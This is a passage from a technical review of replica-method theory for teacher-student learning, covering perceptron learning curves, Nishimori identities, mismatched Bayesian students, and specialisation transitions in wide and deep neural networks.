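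For large α one can solve the equations by hand. Write δ = 1 − q, which is now small. The equation for q gives q̂ ≈ 1/δ. In the other equation √(1 − q²) is approximately √(2δ), and the expectation approaches 3.20, so q̂ ≈ 3.20α/(π√(2δ)). Equating the two expressions gives

√δ ≈ π√2/(3.20α)

For small δ, arccos(q) is approximately √(2δ) and arccos(√q) is approximately √δ. The two errors are therefore

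Gibbs learner: √(2δ)/π ≈ 0.625/α

Majority vote: √δ/π ≈ 0.442/α

Their ratio is √2. Both figures agree with the published decays that Horner and Kühn report, which are 0.62/α for an average over all perceptrons that fit the examples and 0.44/α for the Bayes-optimal classifier. The factor √2 requires only R = q and q → 1, so it also applies to noisy examples if errors are counted as disagreements with the teacher. This is consistent with the result in *Calculation of the learning curve of Bayes optimal classification algorithm*.

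Reaching an error of 1% takes about 62 examples per weight for the Gibbs learner, 44 for the vote and 1,600 for Hebb's rule, whose error falls only as 1/√(2πα). The maximum-margin perceptron comes between the Gibbs learner and the vote. Its replica equations give an error that decays as about 0.50/α, although Horner and Kühn quote 0.57/α. This student is a single optimised estimate instead of a posterior draw, so the calculation must treat R and q separately. As the margin reaches its maximum, q goes to 1 while R stays below 1.

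For large d, the perceptron whose weights are the posterior averages makes the Bayes-optimal prediction, as Barbier and colleagues note. Horner and Kühn also write that no simple perceptron can implement the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is too pessimistic in this limit. Their statement does hold if the weights have to be ±1, since averages of such weights generally lie strictly between −1 and +1.

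### The jump for weights of ±1

With weights of ±1 the equation for q̂ is the same as before, because the labels still come from a sign perceptron. Only the prior has changed, so the equation for q becomes

q = E[tanh(√q̂ V + q̂)]

There is now always a solution with q = 1 and infinite q̂, in which the student is identical to the teacher. Below a certain amount of data there is also a solution with a smaller overlap, and one has to compare their free entropies.

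Z is the fraction of the 2^d students that fit the data, so the entropy f + ln 2 is the logarithm of the number that fit, divided by d. For the solution q = 1, this entropy is zero, because the teacher is a single student and always fits. For the other solution, it starts at ln 2 when there are no data and falls with every example. While it is positive, exponentially many imperfect students fit, and a learner cannot tell which of the fitting students is the teacher. Once it reaches zero, only the teacher is left.

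Near that point the imperfect solution has q ≈ 0.694 and q̂ ≈ 1.57. The terms ln 2 + ψ(q̂) − q̂q/2 add up to 0.4905, and Ψ(q) is −0.3941. The entropy is therefore zero when

α ≈ 0.4905/0.3941 ≈ 1.245

Györgyi predicted this transition with the replica method in 1990. Lucibello and Malatesta also obtain 1.245, as does *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), while Barbier and colleagues quote 1.249. Both values refer to the same transition, and the 0.3% difference is numerical.

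At the transition, the Gibbs learner's error drops from about 25.6% to zero, and the vote's error drops from about 18.7% to zero. Just before the transition, two typical students that fit all the data still differ in about 15% of their weights. No such jump occurs with continuous weights, because the teacher's exact direction has zero volume under the prior. The entropy at q = 1 is therefore minus infinity, and the learner can only approach the teacher gradually.

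One can also understand the threshold by counting bits of information. Identifying a teacher with d binary weights takes d bits, and a label provides at most one bit, so Barbier and colleagues note that perfect generalisation is impossible for α < 1. As the student of a sign perceptron improves, the labels become partly predictable, so each new label provides less information. By the transition, a new label provides only about 0.57 bits, and the average over all the labels so far is 0.80 bits. At that average, collecting d bits takes 1/0.80, or about 1.25, labels per weight.

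Barbier and colleagues studied a different output function, the "symmetric door", which outputs +1 if |z| exceeds a threshold K and −1 otherwise. This output is the same for z and −z, so q = 0 always solves the fixed-point equations. With K ≈ 0.6745, the two labels are equally frequent, and every label provides a full bit of information until α = 1. The optimal learner does no better than guessing up to that point, where its error drops directly from 50% to zero.

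The annealed estimate of 1.448 is about 16% above the replica value for the sign perceptron. It comes from the same calculation stopped at s = 1, with one student copy, but it correctly describes the average number of wrong students that fit the data. Lyuu and Rivin proved in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that, for inputs of ±1, this average grows exponentially with the dimension up to α = 1.44797 and vanishes beyond it. At α = 1.35 and d = 1,000, the annealed exponent gives an average of around e³⁰, or 10¹³, whereas a typical data set leaves no wrong students.

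The solution with the smaller overlap persists past the transition until α ≈ 1.49, a value that matters for algorithms. Its entropy is negative in this range, so it cannot be the logarithm of a number of students. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) interprets this as a failure of replica symmetry for the metastable state. The predicted transition still holds, because beyond it the equilibrium state is the teacher itself, for which the symmetric assumption remains valid.

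## When Bayes-optimal learning makes the replica answer correct

The replica formula assumes that every pair of students drawn from the posterior has the same overlap. If the student is matched, this follows from Bayes' rule under fairly mild conditions. It may be false for a mismatched student, and the formula can then give wrong answers.

### The teacher as one more posterior draw

One can generate a teacher and a data set in two ways. The first is to draw the teacher w* from the prior and let it label the inputs. The second is to draw the data set first, with its overall probability, and then draw w* from the posterior for those data. By Bayes' rule, both procedures produce every combination of teacher and data with the same probability:

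P(w*) P(data | w*) = P(data) P(w* | data)

A matched student's posterior is the last factor on the right. Given the data, the teacher and the sampled students w₁, w₂, ... are therefore independent draws from the same distribution. Replacing the teacher with a student changes no average:

E[g(data, w*, w₂, ..., w_k)] = E[g(data, w₁, w₂, ..., w_k)]

for any bounded continuous function g. These are the Nishimori identities, named after the physicist Hidetoshi Nishimori, and *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (2019) proves them with the same short argument. They are exact for any dimension and any number of examples. However, they are statements about averages over teachers and data sets, so the two sides can differ for one particular teacher.

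### From equal overlaps to a single overlap

If g is the overlap between the first two weight vectors, the left side is the average of R and the right side is the average of q. The averages of any power of R and q are also equal, so R and q have the same distribution. A learner can therefore estimate how close it is to the hidden teacher without a test set, by comparing two of its own posterior draws. If two sign perceptrons drawn from a matched posterior have an overlap of 0.9, each should misclassify about 14.4% of new inputs.

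The overlap distributions could be equal and still broad. To show that they are narrow, suppose the learner also receives a weak measurement of every teacher weight, equal to √γ times the weight plus standard Gaussian noise. By the Nishimori identities, the derivative of the free entropy with respect to γ is half the average overlap. The second derivative is d times a measure of how much the overlap varies between draws for the same data set. The average overlap can only rise from 0 to 1, so the first derivative can increase by at most one half over the whole range of γ. This measure must therefore shrink as d grows, except possibly at isolated values of γ. *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks* (2023) sets out this argument. The overlap could still vary between data sets, and ruling this out requires that the free entropy per dimension varies little between them.

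This excludes replica symmetry breaking. In a spin glass at low temperature, the overlap between two draws takes different values with appreciable probability, however large the system. Giorgio Parisi's theory of replica symmetry breaking describes such cases with a distribution of overlaps. In the matched case, this distribution narrows to a single value at any noise level and for almost any amount of data.

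The expected error of a Bayes-optimal learner also cannot rise with more data, since the learner could always ignore the extra example. The same is true of a matched Gibbs learner, though mismatched learners have no such guarantee. Let p be the share of posterior weight that predicts +1 on some new input, so that the matched Gibbs learner's error there is 2p(1 − p). One more training example leaves p unchanged on average, and the error is a concave function of p, so by Jensen's inequality the average error cannot increase. For example, if p = 0.7, the error is 0.42. If the next example moves p to 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, the error rises to 0.5 or falls to 0.18, which averages 0.34.

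### The conditions

Barbier and Panchenko (2020), in *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference*, state the conditions for a general class of models that includes the perceptron. The student has to know the prior, the likelihood and every hyperparameter, such as the noise level. The teacher's weights must be bounded and independent under the prior, and exchangeable, meaning that renumbering them leaves the statistics of the problem unchanged, as when all input components have the same distribution. The free entropy must also vary little between data sets.

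The student also needs a small amount of side information, because some posteriors have an exact symmetry. The symmetric door, for instance, gives the same output for w and −w, so two posterior draws have overlap +q or −q with equal probability, as do a draw and the teacher. The Nishimori identities still hold, but the overlap does not concentrate on one value.

A noisy reading of each weight, with signal-to-noise ratio ε, removes the ambiguity. The evidence for the correct sign adds up over the weights to about dε, so ε can go to zero as long as dε goes to infinity. With a million weights and ε = 0.001, a single reading gives almost no information about the sign, but all the readings together settle it. The readings do not change the free entropy per dimension in the limit. Barbier and Panchenko's explicit bound on the variance of the overlap needs somewhat more side information. If the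 variance of the total free entropy grows only in proportion to d, the bound vanishes when ε decreases more slowly than d^(−1/4).

Even then, the replica formula determines the overlap of a posterior draw only if a single value of q maximises the free entropy. Two values tie at the transition of the perceptron with ±1 weights, where the imperfect solution and the teacher have equal free entropy. For matched generalised linear models, Barbier and colleagues proved that the overlap, up to its sign, converges to the maximiser wherever it is unique, which is the case for almost every α.

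### Strong replica symmetry

The concentration of the ordinary overlap was already known in 2020. What Barbier and Panchenko added is that overlaps among any number of students also settle on fixed values. For ±1 weights, the overlap of k students is

(1/d) Σᵢ wᵢ⁽¹⁾ wᵢ⁽²⁾ ... wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾

where the sum runs over the d weights and the upper index labels the student. They call this property strong replica symmetry.

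An example shows why two students may not be enough. Suppose the learner knows half of the weights exactly and nothing about the rest in one problem. In another problem, it partly knows every weight, with a posterior mean of ±0.707. The overlap of two students is the average squared posterior mean, which is 0.5 in both problems. The overlap of four students is the average fourth power of the posterior mean, which is 0.5 in the first problem and 0.25 in the second.

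If all these overlaps concentrate, any fixed number of weights become independent under the posterior as d grows. Each weight then has its own distribution, which for a ±1 weight is just the probability of being +1. To prove this, Barbier and Panchenko introduced a second kind of side information, exponentially distributed readings of a vanishing fraction of the weights.

For the perceptron, this adds little to calculating the error, because every example involves every weight and the ordinary overlap is generally sufficient. Barbier and Panchenko expect the result to be most useful for sparse problems, such as error-correcting codes or finding communities in a network, where each observation involves only a few unknowns. Their theorem also does not give the values of the overlap or the free entropy, which have to come from the replica formula or a separate proof of it.

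### A worked example: two Gaussian classes

Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, consider a classification problem that one can solve without replicas. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = √λ y w* + noise

where w* is a unit vector in a random direction and the noise has d independent standard Gaussian components. The inputs form two round clouds whose centres are 2√λ apart. The teacher w* is the direction from one centre to the other, and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio.

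For a candidate direction w of length 1, the log-likelihood is h·w plus terms that do not depend on w, with

h = √λ Σ y x

where the sum runs over the n examples. The data matter only through this one vector. The Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature β is proportional to exp(β h·w) on the sphere, and β = 1 is the matched case.

Multiplying an input by its label gives √λ w* plus fresh noise. The vector h/d therefore has a component a = αλ along the teacher and, for large d, a perpendicular noise component of length √a. The length s of h/d satisfies s² = a² + a, and the cosine of the angle between h/d and the teacher is a/s.

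Now let A be the cosine of the angle between a student and h. Students with a given A form a ring whose volume is roughly (1 − A²)^(d/2), and each has posterior weight exp(dβsA). The product of the two is largest where

A/(1 − A²) = βs

and for large d nearly every draw has this value of A. Perpendicular to h, the draws point in unrelated directions. Two draws therefore share only their components along h, which gives

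q = A² and R = Aa/s

At β = 1 the solution is A = a/s, so both overlaps equal a/(1 + a), as the Nishimori identities require. Chen and El Alaoui obtain the same value of R from a general theorem for small α, which also covers logistic labels. (Their q is a different quantity, the overlap between the parts of two students that are perpendicular to the teacher.)

A student with overlap R misclassifies a new input with probability Φ(−√λ R). The table shows the results for λ = 1 and a = 1, meaning there are as many examples as dimensions.

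| β | R | q | Error of one draw | Error estimated from q | Squared error of the average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.268 | 35.7% | 39.4% | 0.536 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.703 | 27.7% | 24.1% | 0.517 |
| ∞ | 0.707 | 1 | 24.0% | 15.9% | 0.586 |

The fifth column gives the error predicted by comparing two of the learner's draws and assuming R = q. This prediction is correct only at β = 1. It is too high for smaller β and too low for larger β. As β → ∞ the draws agree perfectly, so the predicted error is 15.9%, which only a learner that is given the teacher can achieve, while the actual error is 24.0%.

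The error of a single draw keeps falling as β increases past its matched value, because the draws move closer to h. The posterior average points along h at every β, so its classification error is always the Bayes-optimal 24.0%. Changing β changes only the length of the average weight vector, and its squared distance from the teacher, 1 − 2R + q, is smallest at β = 1.

Replica symmetry holds in every row of the table because any two draws have overlap A². The wrong temperature makes R and q unequal, but it does not necessarily make q fluctuate.

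### Mismatched students

A student can be mismatched in its prior, noise level, temperature or architecture. Some architectural mismatches can be corrected through the likelihood. For example, a perceptron student that lacks some of the teacher's inputs is matched if those inputs are Gaussian and its likelihood treats them as noise. Pure loss minimisation, the limit β → ∞, is also a mismatch unless the labels are noiseless and the loss rules out exactly the students that contradict them.

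One constraint survives any mismatch. Let q_B be the overlap of two matched draws. Given the data, the average of the teacher is the matched posterior average, so R is the average inner product of the matched and the mismatched posterior averages. For weights of unit length, their squared lengths average q_B and q, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

R² ≤ q_B × q

A mismatched student therefore learns nothing about the teacher if the Bayes-optimal learner can learn nothing. The students also cannot align with the teacher without agreeing with one another, although they can agree without aligning with the teacher. In the two-class example, the two sides of the inequality are equal. At β = 2, for instance, 0.593² and 0.5 × 0.703 are both about 0.352.

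### Convex losses keep the symmetry

If the loss is convex in the weights and the log-prior is concave, the posterior is log-concave, so it has a single peak and no separate regions for different draws to occupy. Ridge regression and logistic regression with a Gaussian prior are examples. Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz proved in *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures* (2020) that all overlaps concentrate for such posteriors, whether or not the student is matched. The result also requires bounded, exchangeable weights and a free entropy that varies little.

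Their proof uses the curvature of the loss instead of the Nishimori identities. They add a small ridge penalty ε|w|²/2 to the loss, and the Brascamp-Lieb inequality then shows that the variance of the overlap for a given data set is at most 2/(dε). For d = 1,000,000 weights and ε = 0.01, the standard deviation is at most 0.014. Minimising a strictly convex loss is an extreme case, because there is only one minimum and so q = 1.

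Barbier, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Bayesian linear regression in a model with mismatch*, calculated the error for linear regression when the student assumes a Gaussian prior and possibly the wrong noise distribution. The true prior affects the error only through the mean square of the coefficients. With a squared loss, the posterior average has the same error as ridge regression at every temperature, provided that β multiplies the logarithm of the prior as well as the loss. This is because the posterior is then Gaussian, so its average is also its peak, and changing β alters only its width. This explanation is simpler than the paper's, which relies on the rotational symmetry of the inputs.

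Their formula also shows how badly a replica-symmetric learner can do. With as many examples as coefficients, coefficients with a mean square of 1, and noise of variance 0.25, a student given these values has a mean squared error of 0.39 per coefficient, which is also its posterior variance. A student that assumes a noise variance of 0.01 has a posterior variance of only 0.095, but its actual error is 1.18, which is worse than the error of 1 from setting every coefficient to zero.

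### Where the symmetry breaks

Without matching or convexity, neither argument applies. The clearest results are for recovering a hidden vector from noisy products of pairs of its entries, a simpler problem than learning a network. Camilli, Contucci and Mingione (2021), in *An inference problem in a mismatched setting*, solved the case where the true entries are Gaussian but the student assumes they are ±1. The student knows the noise level and the assumed signal strength μ.

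If the variance of the true entries is zero, the data are pure noise. A student that believes in a strong signal (μ > 1) nevertheless finds many ±1 vectors that seem to explain them. Its posterior is then the same as that of a standard spin glass, and replica symmetry breaks. The broken phase persists when the true entries are small but not zero. The replica-symmetric formula for the free entropy is correct exactly when

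μ × E[V²] ≤ 1

where V is the posterior variance of one ±1 entry, calculated under the replica-symmetric assumption. In other words, the formula fails when the student assumes a strong signal but remains uncertain about too many entries. Camilli and colleagues also proved that the overlap with the truth still concentrates, apart from its sign, when the overlap between students does not. They could not exclude a mixed phase, in which the student has learned something about the truth and the overlap between students still fluctuates.

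Guionnet, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating rank-one matrices with mismatched prior and noise*, extended the solution to a broad class of wrong priors and noise distributions, and to estimates that maximise the posterior. The usual proofs of concentration fail without the Nishimori identities, so their general formula is a Parisi-type formula that optimises over a sequence of overlaps. It depends on the likelihoods only through three numbers, which measure the strength of the noise, the strength of the signal and the size of a term for the length of the estimate. For a matched student, these reduce to one number.

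For example, if the noise is Gaussian with variance Δ* and the student assumes variance Δ, the signal term has strength 1/Δ and the noise term has squared strength Δ*/Δ². Dividing the second by the first gives Δ*/Δ, so a student that assumes a quarter of the true noise variance gives noise four times as much influence, relative to the signal, as a matched student would.

The same ratio determines the outcome in *Phase Transitions in Mismatched Bayesian Inference for the Ising Model* (Sun, Wan and colleagues, 2026), where the unknown is a lattice of ±1 variables and the data are noisy measurements of whether neighbours agree. If the student underestimates the noise, or assumes that neighbours agree more strongly than they do, there can be an "overconfident phase" in which q > 0 but R = 0. The posterior draws then resemble one another but carry no large-scale information about the truth.

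Sun and colleagues predicted this phase with a replica calculation and then found it in Monte Carlo simulations of three-dimensional lattices. When the student overestimated the noise instead, R and q appeared to vanish at the same noise level. The lattices in the temperature-mismatch runs had at most ten sites per side, so they could have missed a very narrow overconfident phase. They found no overconfident phase in two dimensions.

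Temperature has a similar effect in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026), where a student tries to recover a hidden pattern from noisy examples. The student needs the fewest examples when its temperature matches the noise in the data. If its temperature is too low and examples are scarce, it settles on spurious patterns unrelated to the hidden one. The boundaries in the replica-symmetric phase diagram are only approximate away from the matched temperature.

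Some mismatched problems outside convex regression also have simple solutions. *Mismatched Estimation of rank-one symmetric matrices under Gaussian noise* (2021) uses the rotational symmetry of a Gaussian prior to find the limits of estimation when the student has the wrong hyperparameters. *The price of ignorance* (2022) gives a closed formula for the error of a Bayesian estimator that ignores the structure of the noise in a matrix.

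A student can sometimes remove the mismatch by estimating the unknown hyperparameters. In the lattice problem, the mean square of the measurements equals 1 plus the noise variance, so the student can calculate the noise level from it and then the prior's temperature from the mean measurement. When the hyperparameters cannot be calculated this way, Sun and colleagues propose choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. This works for a few unknown numbers if the family of models is correct, but it does not help if the family is wrong, as it presumably is for photographs.

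### Symmetric but hard to sample

Replica symmetry describes the overlap between two posterior draws, but it does not provide a way to obtain them. The perceptron with ±1 weights is an example, because its typical students are isolated points. Malatesta and colleagues call such a posterior frozen. Physicists count freezing as a form of replica symmetry breaking, with overlap 1 between draws of the same point and a lower overlap between different points. Freezing does not contradict the Nishimori identities, because two independent draws almost never pick the same point.

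Suppose a teacher has 10,000 weights of ±1 and there are 10,000 examples, 10% of them mislabelled. The matched inverse temperature is then about 2.2. Reversing one of the teacher's weights changes its output on about 64 examples, about 58 of which it had fitted. This adds about 51 errors on balance and divides the teacher's posterior probability by roughly e¹¹². The teacher is statistically a typical posterior draw, so reversing one weight of a typical student has the same effect. A sampler that changes one weight at a time will practically never leave such a point.

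More noise does not remove this frozen structure if the loss counts errors. Malatesta and colleagues found that it persists at every finite temperature, and they traced it to the sudden jump in the loss at the decision boundary. If the loss instead grows continuously with an example's distance on the wrong side of the boundary, and faster than the square root of that distance, the freezing disappears at any non-zero temperature. However, a student with this smoother loss is no longer matched to randomly flipped labels. Algorithms can also avoid the isolated points by looking for rare, dense regions of good students, which equilibrium sampling would almost never visit.

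The Nishimori identities provide a limited check on a sampler. If R and q differ in a matched problem, the sampler has not reached equilibrium, but it may be stuck even if they agree. In simulations of wide networks, Barbier and colleagues found that the identities held at equilibrium and also when the algorithm was stuck in a metastable state that their theory describes.

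## Calculations for networks as wide as their input

A single-layer network has no hidden units that could learn features of the data. The simplest network that does has one hidden layer of k units, and its output is

output = (1/√k) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x/√d)

Here wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i, σ is the activation function, and the readout vᵢ sets how strongly unit i affects the output. The network has kd hidden-layer weights but only k readouts, so for large d the optimal error is the same whether or not the student knows the readouts in advance.

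### Narrow networks and specialisation

If k stays fixed while d grows, the replica calculation works much as it does for a perceptron. The outputs of teacher and student depend on the input only through 2k inner products, whose covariances are the overlaps between units. For k = 10, there are 100 overlaps between student and teacher units, however large d is. For k = d/2, there would be d²/4, half the number of weights, so using overlaps instead of weights would barely simplify the problem. Physicists therefore worked out the theory of narrow networks, known as committee machines, in the 1990s, but the theory of wide networks remained unsolved for decades.

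Swapping two hidden units with equal readouts leaves the network's output unchanged. When data are scarce, each student unit has the same small overlap with every teacher unit, so the student has learned only the units' collective effect. With more data, this symmetry breaks and each student unit aligns with one teacher unit. This specialisation transition requires, in narrow networks, a number of examples proportional to the number of weights, kd.

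In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to general activation functions and to students that minimise a loss with weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They let d go to infinity before k, so the width is large but much smaller than d. They also assumed that each k × k overlap matrix has one value on its diagonal and another, of order 1/k, everywhere else. If the off-diagonal overlaps were larger, the k(k − 1) pairs of different units would make the variance of the output diverge.

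Besides the symmetric and specialised solutions, they found one they call memorisation, in which independently sampled students agree with one another unit by unit but not with the teacher. It resembles the overconfident phase of mismatched inference on lattices, and the Nishimori identities rule it out for a matched student. Memorisation occurs when weight decay is weak and there are too few data for specialisation. The best weight decay strength therefore changes abruptly as the training set grows.

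The type of transition depends on the activation function. For the error function, an S-shaped curve, the overlap with the teacher jumps at every temperature studied. For ReLU units, which output max(0, z), the overlap grows continuously from zero at moderate temperature but jumps at low temperature (large β). The annealed approximation predicts only the continuous transition for ReLU.

### How much data each component needs

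Expanding σ in Hermite polynomials shows how much data is needed for a wide network, with k proportional to d. Apart from the constant, which can be subtracted, the first three polynomials are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. For standard Gaussian z, polynomials of different degree are uncorrelated, so the teacher's output splits into uncorrelated linear, quadratic, cubic and higher components. The coefficient μ_ℓ is the average of σ(z) times the polynomial of degree ℓ, and the degree-ℓ component contributes μ_ℓ²/ℓ! to the variance of a unit's output.

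The linear component depends on the weights only through the vector Σ vᵢwᵢ, which has d entries. The quadratic component depends on the d × d matrix

S = Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

which is symmetric and so has about d²/2 different entries. The cubic component involves about d³/6 numbers. For d = 1,000 and k = 500, the three components have 1,000, about 500,000 and about 167 million entries, while the network has 500,000 weights.

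When n is of order d, the data are enough to learn only the linear component. The rest of the teacher's output acts as noise, and the optimal student does no better than a linear model. When n is of order d², the linear component is fully known and there are enough examples to learn the matrix S as well, but far too few to learn the cubic component entry by entry. However, all the higher components come from the same kd weights, so a student that finds the weights obtains every component at once. In a wide network, this specialisation is the only way to learn anything beyond the quadratic component from this amount of data.

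How much a student gains by specialising depends on the activation:

| Activation | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic and higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| tanh(2z) | 84% | 0% | 16% |

If the readouts average zero, these are also shares of the variance of the teacher's output. Without specialising, a ReLU student can therefore reduce its error to about 3% of that variance, while a tanh student cannot get below 16%.

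### The replica calculation for wide networks

Barbier and colleagues calculated the error of the matched student in this regime, with k/d and n/d² fixed. Their central assumption is that the outputs of the teacher and any small number of posterior draws are jointly Gaussian on a random new input. This is plausible because each output is a sum over many hidden units. In networks with d = 300, they compared the moment generating function of the outputs with the Gaussian prediction and found an average discrepancy of 1.5%.

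Under this assumption only two numbers matter: the variance of an output and the covariance between the outputs of teacher and student. The mean squared difference between the teacher and one posterior draw is twice the variance minus twice the covariance. The Bayes-optimal prediction has exactly half this error (leaving out label noise), so

error = variance − covariance

The covariance depends on the overlap of every student unit with every teacher unit. If two units have overlap ρ, their components of degree ℓ have covariance (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!) ρ^ℓ. Even after specialisation, each student unit has a sizeable overlap with at most one teacher unit, and its overlaps with the others are of order 1/√d.

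There are about k² of these small overlaps. Each pair contributes to the covariance with a weight of order 1/k, so their squares can add up to about (1/k) × k² × (1/d), which is of order one. Their cubes add up to at most order 1/√d, which vanishes in the limit. Only the quadratic component therefore needs an order parameter of its own. The higher components depend only on the overlap between each student unit and its partner in the teacher.

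This leaves two kinds of order parameter. R₂ is the overlap between the matrix S of the teacher and that of the student. Q(v) is the overlap between paired units whose readouts have size v. For readouts with mean zero and mean square 1, the error is

error = (μ₂²/2)(1 − R₂) + E[v²(G(1) − G(Q(v)))]

where the average is over the readouts and

G(q) = Σ μ_ℓ² q^ℓ/ℓ!, summed over ℓ ≥ 3

The linear component is missing from the formula because the student already knows it.

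Computing the free entropy then requires counting the weight matrices with given values of R₂ and Q. For a perceptron, this count splits into d identical problems about one weight each, but R₂ involves products of four weights, which prevents the split, so Barbier and colleagues treat S itself as the unknown. In a large random matrix of this type, the eigenvalues barely change from one draw to the next, so the student mainly has to learn the eigenvectors. The Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral, from the physics of random matrices, averages over all rotations of one matrix relative to another. It counts the orientations of the student's matrix that agree with the teacher's to a given degree.

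The resulting formula extends the one for generalised linear models. The label term has the same form as before, and each readout size has a term for one weight observed through Gaussian noise. The new term describes recovering the whole matrix S from a noisy copy.

The matrix term may be only approximate. S depends on the same weights as Q, and the exact distribution of S given Q is intractable, so Barbier and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that has the same second moment. For a purely quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, where a rigorous solution exists, their equations seem to predict specialisation in networks narrower than about d, but the rigorous solution has none. The free entropies of the two solutions differ by at most about 1%, so numerical error could explain the disagreement.

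For activations without a quadratic component, the matrix term has no effect, and they conjecture that the formula is exact. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues took the limits in a different order, but their calculation gives the same Bayes-optimal error for these activations when k becomes large. With a quadratic component, the two theories agree for every amount of data only when k/d goes to zero.

### Before and after the transition

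Before specialisation, Q(v) is zero for every unit, but R₂ can be well above zero. The student has then learned a quadratic approximation of the teacher without identifying any of its units. This is possible because different sets of units can produce the same S. If two units have equal readouts and weight vectors w₁ and w₂, replacing these vectors with (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2 leaves S unchanged.

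For a purely quadratic activation and Gaussian weights, all such mixtures are equally plausible, so no amount of data can identify the individual units. The mixtures are no longer equally plausible if the activation has higher components. A prior that allows only weights of ±1 also rules them out, because their weights would be 0 and ±√2. This agrees with *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), which predicts specialisation for ±1 weights with general activations, but for Gaussian weights only if the activation has components beyond the quadratic.

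Before the transition, the error does not depend on whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or ±1, as long as their mean and variance are the same. For ReLU, the error falls gradually as the student learns S. For tanh, the error stays constant because there is no quadratic component to learn, then drops at the transition.

The readouts determine the order in which the student learns the units. A unit with a larger readout has a stronger effect on the labels, so the student needs fewer examples to find it. If all readouts are equal, nearly all units specialise together. If the readouts have several sizes, there are several transitions, and for a continuous distribution of readouts the number of transitions becomes infinite in the limit.

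Barbier and colleagues give an example in which half the readouts have size 1.34 and half 0.45. A unit's contribution to the output variance grows with the square of its readout, so the stronger half accounts for 90% of that variance. With a tanh activation and k = d/2, the weaker units specialise only at n/d² ≈ 5, or about ten examples per weight. The error drops much less there than at the first transition.

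These predictions are for a student that samples the posterior perfectly. In simulations with discrete readouts, the algorithms that Barbier and colleagues tried stayed near the unspecialised error for a time that grew exponentially with d.

### The effect of depth

With two hidden layers and a tanh activation, the student can partly learn the product of the two weight matrices without learning either factor, much as it learns S in a shallow network. Specialisation starts in the first layer. The second layer's overlap can be non-zero only if the first layer's overlap is also non-zero, because the second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs.

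The first-layer units differ in strength even when all the readouts are equal, because each unit affects the output through many second-layer weights, and the sum of these contributions is approximately Gaussian across units. Some therefore specialise earlier than others. For Gaussian readouts the second layer then specialises smoothly, while for equal readouts its overlap and that of the product matrix jump together.

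For three or more hidden layers, the number of possible matrix products grows so quickly that Barbier and colleagues considered only activations with neither a linear nor a quadratic component. This excludes the usual activations, so they used tanh with its linear part removed. All layers then specialise at the same amount of data, and their overlaps decrease from the first layer to the last. Deeper teachers require more examples per layer.

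A purely cubic activation with equal readouts shows why. If the layers have overlaps Q₁, Q₂ and so on, the covariance between the teacher's and student's outputs, divided by the output variance, is Q₁³ for one hidden layer, Q₁⁹Q₂³ for two and Q₁²⁷Q₂⁹Q₃³ for three. With every overlap at 0.9, these ratios are 73%, 28% and 1.6%. Errors in the first layer reduce the ratio the most because every later layer amplifies them. For the same reason, the labels carry the most information about the first layer, which explains its higher overlap.

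The evidence that deeper teachers are harder to learn comes mainly from networks with these unusual activations, but a comparison of one and two hidden layers with ordinary tanh gave the same result.

### A threshold for each unit

The readouts in all these examples are similar in size. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) consider teachers in which a few units matter much more than the rest. They include the factor 1/√k in the readouts, so the squares vᵢ² sum to 1, and number the units from strongest to weakest. The weight vectors have length 1, the labels contain Gaussian noise of variance Δ, and the activation has no quadratic component.

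Their derivation avoids replicas and considers one unit at a time. The student can subtract its best estimate of what all the other units contribute to a label. What remains is the contribution of unit i, the label noise, and the error in that estimate. The last of these is nearly equal to the total error ε, because one unit among many hardly changes it. Unit i therefore behaves like the only unit of a network whose labels have noise of variance Δ + ε, and its signal-to-noise ratio is

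snrᵢ = (n/d) vᵢ²/(Δ + ε)

The overlap qᵢ between this unit and its partner in the teacher is the value of q that maximises

snrᵢ × G(q) + q + ln(1 − q)

The first term is the gain in fitting the labels, and the other two measure how few weight vectors have overlap q. They are twice the corresponding term for a perceptron with Gaussian weights. Near q = 0, G(q) grows at most as q³, while the penalty from the other two terms grows as q²/2, so a very small nonzero overlap is never optimal. As the signal-to-noise ratio rises, a second peak at a larger overlap eventually becomes higher than the one at zero, and the overlap jumps to it. For a purely cubic activation with G(q) = q³, the overlap jumps from zero to about 0.65 at a ratio of about 1.456.

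Unit i is thus learnable if snrᵢ exceeds a threshold that depends only on the activation. Nguyen and Barbier call the number of learnable units the effective width, k_c. Units below the threshold act as additional noise, so the data look as if they came from a teacher with only k_c units and noisier labels.

An unlearned unit contributes vᵢ²G(1) to the error. For a learned unit, G(1) − G(qᵢ) is approximately 1/snrᵢ, so its contribution is about

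vᵢ²/snrᵢ = (Δ + ε) d/n

The readout cancels, so every learned unit adds about the same error, however strong it is. The total error is therefore of order k_c d/n for the learned units, plus the sum of vᵢ² over the unlearned ones.

### From thresholds to scaling laws

Suppose now that the readouts fall as a power law, vᵢ ∝ i^(−b) with b > 1/2. The last learnable unit is the one whose signal-to-noise ratio is just above the threshold. Since Δ + ε changes little once ε is small, this means that (n/d) k_c^(−2b) is roughly constant, so

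k_c ~ (n/d)^(1/(2b))

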